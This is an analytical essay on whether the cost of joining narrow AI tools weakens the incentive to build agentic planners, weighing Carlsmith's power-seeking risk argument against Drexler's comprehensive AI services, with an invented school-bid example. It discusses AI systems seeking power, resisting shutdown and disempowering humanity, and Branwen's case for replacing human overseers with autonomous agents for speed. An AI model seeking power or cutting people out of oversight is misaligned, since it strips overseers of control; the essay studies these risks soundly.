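# Integration and coordination costs as a limit on combining narrow AI tools

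## Narrow tools, whole workflows and the incentive to build planners

Many AI products do one bounded kind of task, such as translating a letter or transcribing a meeting. But much paid work, such as constructing a building or settling an insurance claim, takes many steps that depend on one another. Somebody has to put the steps in order, judge each result and go back when something changes. Getting separate AI tools to do such work together takes time and money. People who study AI disagree about how much it takes and how developers will respond. Some expect developers to turn to AI systems that plan and run a whole job themselves. One of the main arguments for fearing a catastrophe from AI assumes strong demand for planning systems of roughly that kind, so the difficulty of combining narrow tools bears on how dangerous AI is likely to be.

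A narrow tool is an AI system that does one bounded kind of task and does not decide what happens next. GreaterWrong's short reference page *AI Services (CAIS)* similarly defines an "AI service" as one that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is the standard example. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes it as an episodic task that takes in text, produces text and then ends. Drexler adds that a translation system might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry or history and still be narrow, because "narrow" here refers to the task rather than to how much the system knows.

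That point has grown more important since 2019. Developers now build many products on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted for many uses. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults Drexler's report for neglecting these models and argues that they have changed what specialisation means in AI. The same language model can check contract clauses in one product and run a week-long software project in another. The products differ in the job the developer gives the model and the actions the surrounding software allows.

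A workflow is a series of dependent steps that together produce something a customer or employer will pay for. Economists who study automation have usually represented work as independent tasks and asked how well a machine can do each one. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) object that this approach ignores the order of the tasks, which affects what a firm will automate. Their model represents production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete to have anything to sell. They give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Even an excellent tool for drafting reports would help the data scientist little if the data arrived a week late.

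The data scientist's sequence runs in one direction, but in many real workflows a late discovery forces changes to work that everyone thought was finished.

### An invented example: bidding for a building contract

Suppose a construction firm wants to bid for a contract to build a primary school. (The firm, the school and all the figures below are invented.) The firm must read the tender, in which the client states what it wants and on what terms. It must also estimate costs, check the legal terms, schedule staff, write the bid and answer the client's questions. Suppose also that the firm has bought a narrow tool for each of these six steps, and that all six tools work well.

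Two weeks before the deadline the client issues an amendment. The school must now open in September instead of January, and each day of delay will cost the builder £5,000. The tender tool summarises the amendment correctly. Then the trouble starts:

- The earlier date calls for a second crew, so the schedule changes.
- The second crew means agency labour, so the cost estimate changes.
- The daily penalty is a legal term, but how much it matters depends on how likely the new schedule is to slip, so the legal check now needs the schedule.
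- The price needs an allowance for the penalty, so the cost estimate changes again.
- The draft bid promises quiet working hours, which the new schedule breaks.
- Last week, in answer to a question, the firm told the client that it never works weekends. It will have to now.

Each tool can redo its own step once somebody gives it the right input, but the work between the steps remains. Somebody must notice that the amendment affects much more than the tender summary, decide what to redo first, transfer the new figures between steps, and catch the outdated promise about weekends. Somebody must also judge whether the job is still worth bidding for, which isn't part of any of the six steps. In a firm without AI, a bid manager does all this, and the cost goes unnoticed because it is part of the manager's salary.

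Six steps make fifteen pairs, and this one amendment affects at least seven of them. Ten steps would make forty-five pairs. Not every pair matters in every job, but the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of steps, and a firm often learns which ones matter only when something changes.

Integration cost is the cost of making separate tools work together and keeping them working. If the scheduling tool exports a file that the estimating tool cannot open, somebody has to write a converter, test it, and rewrite it when either vendor updates its product. Integration cost also covers redesigning people's work around the tools. Coordination cost is the recurring cost of passing work between people or systems, in the form of lost context, checking, waiting and rework. Malone and Crowston's survey *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* describes coordination as managing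 dependencies among activities. Demirer and colleagues include a version of coordination cost in their model, where each boundary between two jobs forces a hand-off of unfinished work. A firm can avoid hand-offs by making jobs broader, but then it has to pay for workers with all the skills those jobs require.

A firm can often trade one kind of cost for the other. Linking the schedule to the estimate, so that the price updates automatically, has a large upfront cost but then saves an estimator an hour at every change. The link is worth building for a firm that bids every week, but a firm that bids twice a year may never recover the cost, so its estimator keeps retyping numbers.

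### What counts as a planner

Instead of joining the tools, a firm could hand the whole bid to one AI system with an instruction such as "submit a bid by the 14th that leaves us a margin of at least 6%". The system would work out the steps, carry them out and revise them when the amendment arrives.

A system that can do this is an agentic planner, meaning that it makes and carries out plans towards an objective, using a model of the world. The definition comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith's central case is ordinary human planning, such as arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. The planner represents which actions lead to which outcomes, and it picks actions whose outcomes score well by its criteria. The definition deliberately leaves open how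 the system does this. The system doesn't need an explicit formula for its objective or long-term goals, it doesn't have to plan all the time, and it may consist of many parts, none of which plans by itself. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, meets the definition, but a thermostat does not, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request if it does not select its output to advance an objective.

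A planner may also have strategic awareness, which means it can accurately represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world, and uses that representation in its plans. Carlsmith's two test questions are what would happen if the system had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. A strategically aware planner could answer them about as well as a human can. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans very well but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

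A system can plan without being strategically aware. To win the contract, the building firm's planner needs a good model of clients, rivals and the market for bricklayers, but it much less obviously needs to understand what it could gain by resisting shutdown. Perhaps a system cannot have the commercial knowledge without that understanding, since a model of how clients and rivals behave is partly a model of power. Still, evidence that firms want planners is only partial evidence that they want strategically aware ones.

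Firms can already buy systems that do much of this. In 2026, Forkast, a trade news outlet, described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to sell agents for workflows across several applications that junior staff and contractors had previously handled. The dispute is therefore about how much of the world's work will go to planners, and how far the difficulty of combining narrow tools explains it.

### The six-premise argument

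Carlsmith's report is where the dispute acquires its stakes. It concerns AI systems that plan, have strategic awareness, and also outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The argument has six premises, each about what happens by 2070 and each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith attached a rough probability to every one:

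1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build versions that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
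5. The power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered practically all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in how good humanity's future could be (95%).

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. He asked readers to treat such numbers as very tentative. The total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried optimistic and pessimistic values for the premises.

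Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, labels the second premise "Incentives" and lists it among the places where a critic might push back, though his own objections lie elsewhere. Narrow tools bear more directly on this premise than on the others. Carlsmith accepted it mainly because planning and strategic awareness look useful for so much of what people want done. He left a 20% chance that it is false, largely because they might be less necessary than they look. For instance, collections of specialised systems might do the work without adding up to a strategically aware planner.

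If narrow tools could capture most of the value, the premise would weaken. Cutting the second figure from 80% to 40% and leaving the others alone would lower the product from about 5% to about 2.6%. The total risk would probably fall by less than half because, as Carlsmith points out, a catastrophe could happen even if not all six premises hold. People might build these systems out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong commercial reason, and systems outside his definition might also seek power.

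Carlsmith also uses the word "incentive" in an unusually wide sense. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer wants a table that burns. Likewise, a construction firm that only wants a finished bid has an incentive to use an AI system with a model of the world and objectives of its own if such a planner is the cheapest way to get one. In this sense of the word, the premise that there are incentives to build planners depends partly on what the alternatives cost.

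### Three claims inside the integration argument

The argument from integration costs conflates three claims, any of which could be true while another is false. The value claim is that much of the value AI has yet to deliver lies in whole workflows. The joining-cost claim is that connecting narrow tools captures that value only at high cost. The planner-cost claim is that an agentic planner captures it at lower cost.

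Some simple arithmetic shows how they fit together. Take the building firm as it stands, with six tools and a bid manager who carries the work between them. Let W be what the firm would gain in a year if AI handled the whole workflow, over and above what it gains now. Let J be the yearly cost of joining the six tools well enough to do that, and P the yearly cost of having a planner do it, including fees, checking and the price of its mistakes. The firm has three options. Leaving things alone gains it nothing, joining the tools gains it W − J, and using a planner gains it W − P. The planner's advantage over the better of the other two is

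(W − P) − max(W − J, 0) = min(W, J) − P.

So either a small W or a small J is enough to keep the incentive small. With W at £40,000, J at £30,000 and P at £10,000, the planner beats its nearest competitor by £20,000 a year. If the software vendors agree on a common file format and J drops to £12,000, the planner's advantage shrinks to £2,000, which is hardly a strong incentive. If J stays at £30,000 but the bid manager already does the joining so well that W is only £8,000, the firm buys nothing. If W and J keep their original values but the planner makes errors that take an estimator weeks to find, raising P to £35,000, the firm joins its tools instead.

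The arithmetic treats bids produced by joined tools and by a planner as equally good. It also covers only one buyer, whereas a developer adds up the gains over every customer it might serve. Finally, P includes only the costs that fall on the firm, so it omits any risk that planners create for everybody else. A firm could therefore have good reason to buy a planner even if other people had reason to object.

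Three positions on the question differ mostly over which of these quantities is large. The first is that whole workflows need an agentic planner, because work that must adapt to changing circumstances needs a single system that can plan across all of it (large W, large J, small P). The second, Drexler's comprehensive AI services model, treats coordination as another bounded service that AI systems can supply to each other, which would keep J low. The third is that people and firms will combine the tools themselves by rearranging jobs and routines around them, which leaves less for a planner to add. This position draws support from Demirer and colleagues, who expect the larger and longer-run effects of AI to come from reorganising production. The size of W depends on how badly one unautomated or poorly done step holds back the others. Economists study this with O-ring production models, in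 which the qualities of the steps multiply, so a single bad step can spoil the result.

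## The case that whole workflows call for an agentic planner

The building firm gets one attempt at the school contract, so it cannot submit many bids and learn from which ones the client likes. Somebody has to work out in advance what each choice would lead to, such as whether a second crew would save enough time to justify its wages, and then commit to one. Carlsmith expects demand for agentic planners mainly because so much valuable work is like this. He sees planning as a powerful and general way to get a particular result out of an environment, especially a complex and unfamiliar one that allows little trial and error. Developing a product that sells, running a successful experiment and achieving a military objective all seem to call for planning.

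Splitting a job into parts doesn't obviously remove the need for an agentic planner. Carlsmith points out that many sub-tasks have the same structure as the whole. Gathering information efficiently, for example, means choosing what to look up next based on what has turned up so far. He extends the point to systems that never act on the world. A system that only forecasts construction costs might forecast better if it planned which records to consult and which lines of reasoning to pursue. If so, a developer who tries to build six excellent narrow tools could end up with a small planner inside each.

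His case for strategic awareness is similar but seems to apply to fewer tasks. A system that deals with people and organisations needs to understand what is going on and what routes to its objective are open, so anyone who wants help with business, military or political strategy will want a system that can recognise and use sources of real power. This argument is persuasive for a task like running an election campaign, but less persuasive for one like pricing bricks.

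### Sequencing, judgment and adaptation

"Planning" covers several things that a bid manager does, and some are much easier to do with ordinary software than others. The natural comparison is with a fixed pipeline, meaning a set of narrow tools whose order and any branches people specified in advance.

Sequencing means deciding what to do in what order and which results to send where. When the client moved the school's opening to September, the schedule had to change before anyone could recalculate the cost. A fixed pipeline can handle this if a developer writes a rule that a new completion date triggers the schedule, then the estimate, then the legal check, then the price. Spreadsheets work in much the same way, recalculating every cell that depends on an edited one. Loops are more awkward. A large allowance for the late penalty might justify a third crew, which would change the schedule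 and therefore the allowance. A developer can still handle this with a rule such as "repeat until the price moves by less than £1,000". The firm pays for all this integration work, mostly upfront.

Judgment means deciding whether a result is good enough, such as whether the new schedule is realistic or the job is still worth having at a margin of 4%. A pipeline can include judgment as a written threshold or as one more narrow tool that scores schedules, provided the firm can state its criterion or has enough past cases to train the tool. A firm that has bid for only nine schools doesn't have enough cases, though a general language model might score the schedule without special training. That model would still be a narrow tool, because it would only read the schedule and return a score. Judgment is harder to include when the right criterion depends on something outside the step. A pipeline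 with a 6% threshold would reject the bid, but the firm might gladly accept 4% if the same client plans to build four more schools.

Adaptation means changing the workflow by adding, dropping or inventing steps. The firm's statement that it never works weekends is the best example. Nobody had linked the file of client questions to the schedule, because nobody expected an answer in that file to limit the schedule. Somebody has to notice the conflict, see that it matters and invent a step that was never in the workflow, which is writing to the client to correct the answer. A fixed pipeline has branches only for the changes its designers foresaw. Worse, it may fail to detect a case they didn't foresee and send out the bid with the contradiction still in it.

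So the case for a planner is strongest for adaptation, weaker for judgment and very weak for sequencing. The value of adaptation depends on how often surprises occur and how much they cost. Suppose the firm receives fifty amendments a year and a pipeline handles forty-five of them correctly. If the other five are trivial, a planner adds little value. But if one of them makes a profitable school unprofitable, nearly all of the planner's value could come from handling that one amendment.

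Repetition also gradually reduces surprises, because the designers of a pipeline that runs every day can add a branch after each one. This gradual repair doesn't work for workflows that meet Carlsmith's conditions of novelty and little room for trial and error.

### The cost of automating tasks one at a time

Developers might build planners even for tasks that don't require planning, if that turns out to be the most efficient option. Carlsmith argues that most useful tasks may lack the large collections of examples needed to train a dedicated system, so it may be more efficient to train one system that can learn new tasks from very little data. The best way to get such a system might be to train planners with a broad picture of how the world works and then adjust them to particular jobs. Carlsmith credits this suggestion to the AI researcher Richard Ngo.

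The saving depends on the number of tasks. Suppose a general learner costs F to train and a further a to adapt to each task, while a dedicated tool costs c per task. For n tasks, the general learner is cheaper when F + an < cn, or n > F/(c − a). With invented figures of £100 million for F, £50,000 for a and £1 million for c, it is cheaper from 106 tasks. The economy contains far more tasks than that and keeps producing new ones. As Nick Bostrom stressed in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, some tasks would have changed by the time programmers had written special software for all of them.

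Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example of how small these tasks can be. At a dinner, a biologist described looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and they could easily train a system for it. Patel instead took the example to show that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their job. Building one just for this lab's macrophages, he argued, wouldn't be worthwhile. He also wrote that AI systems at the time had no robust and efficient way to pick up such skills, so in his view developers had yet to produce the cheap general learner.

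This argument is weakest in its step from "general learner" to "planner". Carlsmith mentions GPT-3, a foundation model from OpenAI, as a possible sign of the pattern. But a general model can do a narrow job, such as checking contract clauses, without planning anything. The shortage of data is a good reason to expect general models, but a weaker reason to expect those models to be planners.

The argument is stronger for the knowledge behind strategic awareness. A system trained on large amounts of internet text will learn a great deal about people, money, computers and power, and Carlsmith notes that such training is a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. He adds that planning might also emerge unintentionally in a sufficiently sophisticated system, though he gives this less weight than usefulness.

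### Why tools tend to become agents

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen makes a broader argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's 2011 proposal that advanced AI should work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves a person to decide whether to drive it. Karnofsky says a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action is best, but the tool then reports the answer while the agent acts on it. "Tool" here means a system whose suggestions people carry out, so Karnofsky's tools need not be narrow.

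One half of Branwen's argument concerns the delay a human overseer adds between calculation and action. If the overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. As the software improves, the overseer accounts for a growing share of the delay. Eventually it becomes worthwhile to replace the overseer with something faster, even if it is worse in other respects.

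People can also stop making a system more accurate. In "advanced chess", where humans and chess programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later chose among the program's suggestions. Branwen writes that from around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided who won.

Approval by a person is a coordination cost, so this half of the argument applies directly to joining steps. But a fixed pipeline can remove the people between steps just as a planner can. Branwen counts a trading program that buys and sells without approval as an agent, though it may do one bounded task and have no plan beyond the next trade. The building firm could likewise let its estimating tool send figures straight into the bid, which would remove a delay without creating a planner.

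Branwen's example from YouTube comes closer to showing the value of looking ahead. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. Its engineers then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards that follow its actions, to account for the later effects of each recommendation. One of the engineers called the change the largest single launch improvement in two years. Optimising a whole sequence of recommendations worked better than optimising each one alone. However, YouTube can test recommendations on an enormous number of viewers and measure the results, which the building firm cannot do.

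The other half of the argument is that a system that can act can learn better, because it can choose what to learn from, how long to compute on a hard case, how to adjust its own design and which experiments to run. The gains can be large. Suppose the task is to find the cut-off point on a line that separates two classes. With randomly chosen examples, the number needed to get the error down to ε grows roughly like 1/ε. A system that picks each example itself can halve the remaining interval every time, so the number grows like log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten examples instead of about a thousand. AlphaGo reached professional level by imitating human games and passed the best humans only after playing against itself. Experts also avoid terrible moves, so a system that only imitates them never learns how to answer one.

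However, most of these choices happen during training or inside a single computation. A developer can let a translation system choose its own training examples and then sell a product that only translates. This half of the argument therefore gives AI laboratories a strong reason to use agents in building AI, but gives the construction firm much less reason to have one run its bids. Both halves of the argument apply to research and diagnosis, where the goal of the workflow is to find something out. A chemist who chooses the next experiment is deciding both how to learn and which step to take next.

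Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must at least equal the best tool. An agent can always decline to act and just report its answer, as the tool would have done. The proof assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. Branwen concedes that agents are harder to implement, can need much more computation to train and may use data more efficiently or less. An agent that matches a tool after enough training could still be the more expensive way to produce a bid. Branwen expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, and allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption.

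### Tool World and Agent World

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue bluntly in *The future of AI is already written* that developers will inevitably build agents that fully replace human workers, because such agents will offer "immense utility that mere AI tools cannot". They write for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their example is that a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The example leaves out narrow tools that work unattended, such as a robot vacuum on a timer, which cleans the floor of an empty room. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the inevitability and argues that people can still choose which kinds of technology to develop first.

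*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them, and that a system needs more initiative to finish longer tasks.

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tries to put a number on the difference between tools and agents. Sytsma simulates an advanced economy from 2025 to 2045 under two extreme assumptions. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", AI systems can replace workers and researchers outright. Let K be the stock of physical capital, A the level of technology, H the number of human workers and N the number of AI agents. Output is then

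Tool World: K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

where ω, the number of human workers that one agent is worth, lies between 1 and 10. The number of agents rises with investment in computing hardware and can accelerate from some year between 2026 and 2030. Agents also do research, each worth 1 to 20 human researchers. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers 10% to 90% more productive and has no other effect. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities.

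| Scenario in Sytsma's model | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few explosive runs pull up the average for Agent World. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be about 1.65 times as large as Tool World after twenty years (1.046/1.020, to the twentieth power), whereas the average across all runs is about 3.6 times. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of runs, in which agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade differ by much more, from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

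Sytsma doesn't separately estimate how much of the gap comes from autonomy, and the two worlds differ in several other ways. In the model, tools help a bricklayer or a nurse only through the inventions of better-equipped researchers, and buying more computing hardware doesn't make the tools more useful. Agents, by contrast, can be many times as productive as people and can multiply in number.

In the Agent World formula, the gain in output depends heavily on the number of agents, even when their autonomy is held constant. Suppose agents are fully autonomous and exactly as productive as people, and capital and technology are fixed. One agent for every ten human workers would raise output by about 6% in total, which adds roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over twenty years. One agent for every human worker would raise output by 57%, or about 2.3 points a year. In Sytsma's own analysis,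 too, the strongest predictor of the gap was how many agents a given amount of computing power could run.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that W, the value of automating whole workflows, could be enormous if AI labour becomes cheap and plentiful. It provides little evidence about J, the cost of joining narrow tools. Neither world includes an automatic pipeline that runs with nobody in the loop, and Sytsma notes that the model ignores the costs of coordination between agents. The model also assumes that the agents are safe. Sytsma calculates that safety or other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current output would be enough to make Tool World the better choice for society up to 2045.

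### Carlsmith's cautions

Carlsmith is wary of his own argument from the usefulness of planning, because it may generalize too readily from people, the most familiar example of anything that does complicated work. His impression is that claims of the form "humans do this task using that ability, so AI will need it as well" have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021 had little of the broad understanding of what is going on that driving had seemed to require. It was unclear whether the systems that wrote computer code or played the strategy game StarCraft did the high-level planning that an observer might have thought essential. It also isn't obvious that squirrels plan in the human sense when they bury nuts for the winter.

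A bid manager handles the school amendment by picturing the whole job and thinking ahead. Carlsmith's own caution makes this only weak evidence that software must work the same way. The argument from adaptation is somewhat less vulnerable to this objection because it rests on what a fixed pipeline lacks, not on how people work. But a fixed pipeline is only one alternative to a planner, and probably the least flexible one.

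Specialisation is another reason for doubt. Factories benefit from workers who do one thing well, and a highly specialised AI system may have less need for planning or strategic awareness. Carlsmith leaves open what several specialised systems might amount to together, and suggests that a set of them could do a chief executive's planning. Developers might also avoid building planners because of the risks, or because it might be possible to wrong a planner. Even if planners arrive, he expects the economy to also include a wide variety of systems that don't plan.

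Carlsmith's case rests mostly on usefulness, so he writes that it would be a substantial source of comfort if planners turned out not to be *uniquely* useful for the tasks people want done. Unique usefulness is a demanding standard, because a planner could be very useful to the building firm and still not meet it if another arrangement of AI systems could handle the September amendment about as well.

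## The comprehensive-AI-services reply: coordination is one more service

Drexler proposed such an arrangement in 2019, two years before Carlsmith's report. In his comprehensive AI services (CAIS) model, many AI systems each provide a bounded service, and some of those services are building new services or coordinating existing ones. Together, the systems could do anything a general AI agent could. On this view, AI systems could also do the bid manager's work of coordinating the tools, and the building firm could buy that service just as it buys estimating.

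Drexler argues against a narrower kind of system than Carlsmith's agentic planner. He defines an "AGI agent" (artificial general intelligence agent) as a single, opaque, autonomous system that contains all its own skills, modifies itself and tends to pursue goals in the wider world. He concludes that such agents "offer no compelling value". But a developer could train a planner, stop it learning and rent it to construction firms to prepare bids. That planner wouldn't be an AGI agent in Drexler's sense, so the firms could have good reason to want it even if he is right about AGI agents.

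### What makes a service bounded

A service is bounded in its task, resources and time. An estimating service, for example, receives a schedule, prices it in perhaps a minute of computing, returns a figure and stops. Drexler argues that improving such a system tends to keep it within its bounds. A developer who optimises for both quality and efficiency penalises any computation that doesn't help with the task, and so would favour an estimating service that spent no time on anything else.

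A bounded task can still be very hard. One of Drexler's main examples is engineering design, which uses limited materials, time and money to achieve a goal that is also limited in space, time and value. A service can even be an agent, such as a self-driving car.

The term "service" in comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is broader than "narrow tool", because it includes services whose whole job is to coordinate others by deciding what happens next. An orchestrator is the component that divides a job, assigns the parts and combines the results, and CAIS needs orchestrators at many levels.

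### Services that build and coordinate other services

No single service needs every skill, but customers keep wanting new services, so the system as a whole needs a general ability to add skills. Drexler breaks that ability into ordinary engineering tasks: defining what a new service should do, designing, testing and deploying it, collecting feedback, and upgrading it. AI systems could do each of these tasks as a service too.

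This directly answers the worry that the economy has too many small tasks to automate one at a time. In the earlier invented figures, a dedicated tool cost £1 million and adapting a general learner to a new task cost £50,000. If a development service could produce a dedicated tool for £40,000, the general learner would never recover its training cost, however many tasks there were. But a service able to build tools for almost any task would probably be a general learner itself. CAIS allows for this, with a general development service producing mostly narrow tools.

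Drexler counts coordination as a service too, writing that a fully developed CAIS would include "the service of coordinating and providing a seamless interface to other services". He also says that "comprehensive" in his model means effectively the same as "general" in AGI, so anyone who thinks an agent could offer more has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, perhaps as infeasible. By definition, then, CAIS can do whatever an agent can do. But the definition doesn't determine the cost J of joining the firm's tools, which might be low or ruinous even if somebody sells coordination.

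Drexler's sketch of an engineering-design system gives a better idea of what the coordination would involve:

- One component talks with the client and turns remarks and sketches into a rough concept.
- Another turns the concept into a formal specification, going back and forth to refine it.
- The core generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and repeats.
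- A shared library keeps earlier designs for reuse.

The school bid would fit this structure quite well. The September opening enters the specification as a changed constraint, and the core then tries new combinations of crews, prices and penalty allowances. It handles the loop between the schedule and the allowance with a few more rounds of generating and testing. This is more flexible than a fixed pipeline, because nobody has to write a rule for every knock-on effect. The promise about weekends is harder to handle. The firm made it in a reply to a client's question, so the core will reject a schedule that breaks it only if some component has added it to the specification.

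### The joining that a general agent hides

Drexler replies that putting all of a planner's skills in one system only hides the problem of joining them. If a general agent can use its legal knowledge to correct its own schedule, some mechanism inside it must carry information from one skill to the other, and engineers could presumably use that kind of mechanism to connect separate services. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," he writes about design. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an admirer's guide to his work, describes a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as a cornerstone of his thinking. That rejection is relevant here because people's skills come already joined, so it is easy to imagine an artificial mind and forget that its skills must be joined too.

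The argument establishes that integration takes everyone some effort, but not that it takes everyone the same amount. A developer who trains one network on whole bids doesn't have to specify the internal connections, because the training process finds them. If six vendors sell six services, somebody has to design the connections or persuade the vendors to train their services together.

In correspondence with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had summarized the report, Drexler suggested some ways to narrow this gap. Services could pass each other vectors (lists of numbers that encode meaning) instead of text, and developers could jointly tune services that often work together. Shah replied that tighter integration makes it harder for people to see what information each service has and what it does. That visibility is one of the main safety reasons for preferring services. CAIS may be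 able to match a general agent's integration, but it might have to become more like a general agent to do so.

### How much the parts of a job need to share

The effort of coordination also depends on how much information the parts have to exchange. Drexler thinks they usually need to exchange little, because knowledge and information flow come in clusters. A company that builds and runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, but would gain little by merging the daily work of all four. Managing across these fields overlaps only slightly with the work in any one of them. The manager needs to know when the reactor will be ready, for instance, but can leave the thickness of its walls to the engineers.

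A coordinator also reduces the number of connections. Six tools linked through one coordinator need six links instead of fifteen, and ten tools need ten instead of forty-five. But the coordinator must still handle the dependencies between them. For example, a daily penalty matters more when the schedule is tight, which isn't purely a matter of scheduling or law.

Drexler's most striking evidence comes from a machine-translation system described in 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small "expert" networks, chosen from thousands. The experts started with the same design and came to specialise in different features of the text during training, without anybody assigning them roles. The approach allowed models with up to a thousand times the capacity. This is good evidence that division of labour is useful, but the manager and the experts learned together inside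 one system, so it is much weaker evidence about the cost of joining tools from separate companies.

Developers mostly build AI systems by starting with parts and putting them together. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, combines components for vision, planning, speech recognition and interpreting language. Drexler also thinks people find combining services daunting because they imagine starting with a universal system and having to divide it into services.

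That seems right as a description of how developers make products, but customers don't usually divide their jobs into tasks. The client didn't split the school tender into six tasks or list the seven consequences of the amendment. Somebody has to do that work for every new job, even if developers built all the services from the bottom up.

A coordinating service would have far more experience to draw on than the firm's own bid manager, who has seen only nine schools. Drexler points out that developers can pool the experience of every copy of a system. If a thousand firms used the same service, a problem that each firm met once in ten years would come up about a hundred times a year. Much of what looks like adaptation from inside one firm would be routine for the service. But a developer that rents out planners can pool experience in the same way, so this argument favors AI over the bid manager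 more than it favors services over planners.

### Matching tasks to services by proximity

If thousands of services are available, an orchestrator needs a way to find the right one. Drexler proposes a method that online shops already use to recommend products. A neural network represents each task and each service as a vector, which works like a set of coordinates. Training places tasks close to the services that do them well, taking into account the kind of task, the subject, the output and conditions such as speed or safety. To find a service, the orchestrator looks for a vector s that points in nearly the same direction as the task's vector t. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

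cos(t, s) = (t · s) / (|t| × |s|)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. In a space with many dimensions, two random vectors will almost always score close to 0.

Real systems use tens to thousands of unlabelled dimensions, but this invented example uses three, which stand for calculation, law and writing, in that order. The estimating service is at (1, 0.1, 0), the legal check at (0.1, 1, 0.3) and the bid writer at (0, 0.2, 1). The firm's two tasks are "reprice the job with a second crew", at (0.9, 0.2, 0.1), and "work out what the late penalty could cost us", at (0.7, 0.7, 0.1).

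| Task | Estimating | Legal check | Bid writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprice with a second crew | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Work out the cost of the penalty | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.24 |

The repricing task clearly belongs with the estimating service. The penalty question produces a tie because it needs both law and calculation. The scores don't show that the legal check must establish what triggers the penalty before the estimating service can price it, or that the price also depends on how likely the schedule is to slip.

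The search itself takes little computation. Drexler cites an algorithm that can find the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds. He pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks, with broad services as large tiles. A task that falls in a gap goes to a development service, which trains a new tool to fill it, so the first use is slow and expensive. For gaps that development services can't fill, he imagines still broader services that do AI research.

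Matching finds a service for a task that somebody has already stated. It doesn't divide the bid into tasks, put them in order or detect that an earlier result is out of date. It also relies on similarity, which doesn't show whether one task depends on another. The staffing schedule and the answers to the client call for different skills, so they would probably lie far apart in the space, even though the promise about weekends ties one to the other. Drexler expects high-level services to handle these problems by delegating to narrower ones and coordinating them, and he doesn't claim that matching solves them. But the mechanism he describes in most detail covers the easiest part of the bid manager's job.

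### Ngo's dilemma and Shah's answer

Richard Ngo, who had discussed CAIS with Drexler over several months, argued in 2019 that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Drexler has quoted a similar objection from another critic, who thought that splitting AI systems into services might "fail to capture the heart of intelligence".

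Ngo's example was the critique he was writing. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had built up from conversations, reading and wide background knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how to split the work of understanding an idea between several services, or how a service that did the understanding would work with another that wrote the essay. He accepted that a general system might contain modules, but argued that if people had to specify the modules' roles, or even understand them, the result would be uncompetitive with modules that training had shaped freely. He also expected many services to need the same underlying abilities, which would make it more efficient to build those abilities once, in a single system.

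He was especially doubtful about the overseer, the service that would combine the others to do new tasks. It would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor complicated plans. A time limit is part of what makes a service bounded, and the overseer would have the most difficulty working within one.

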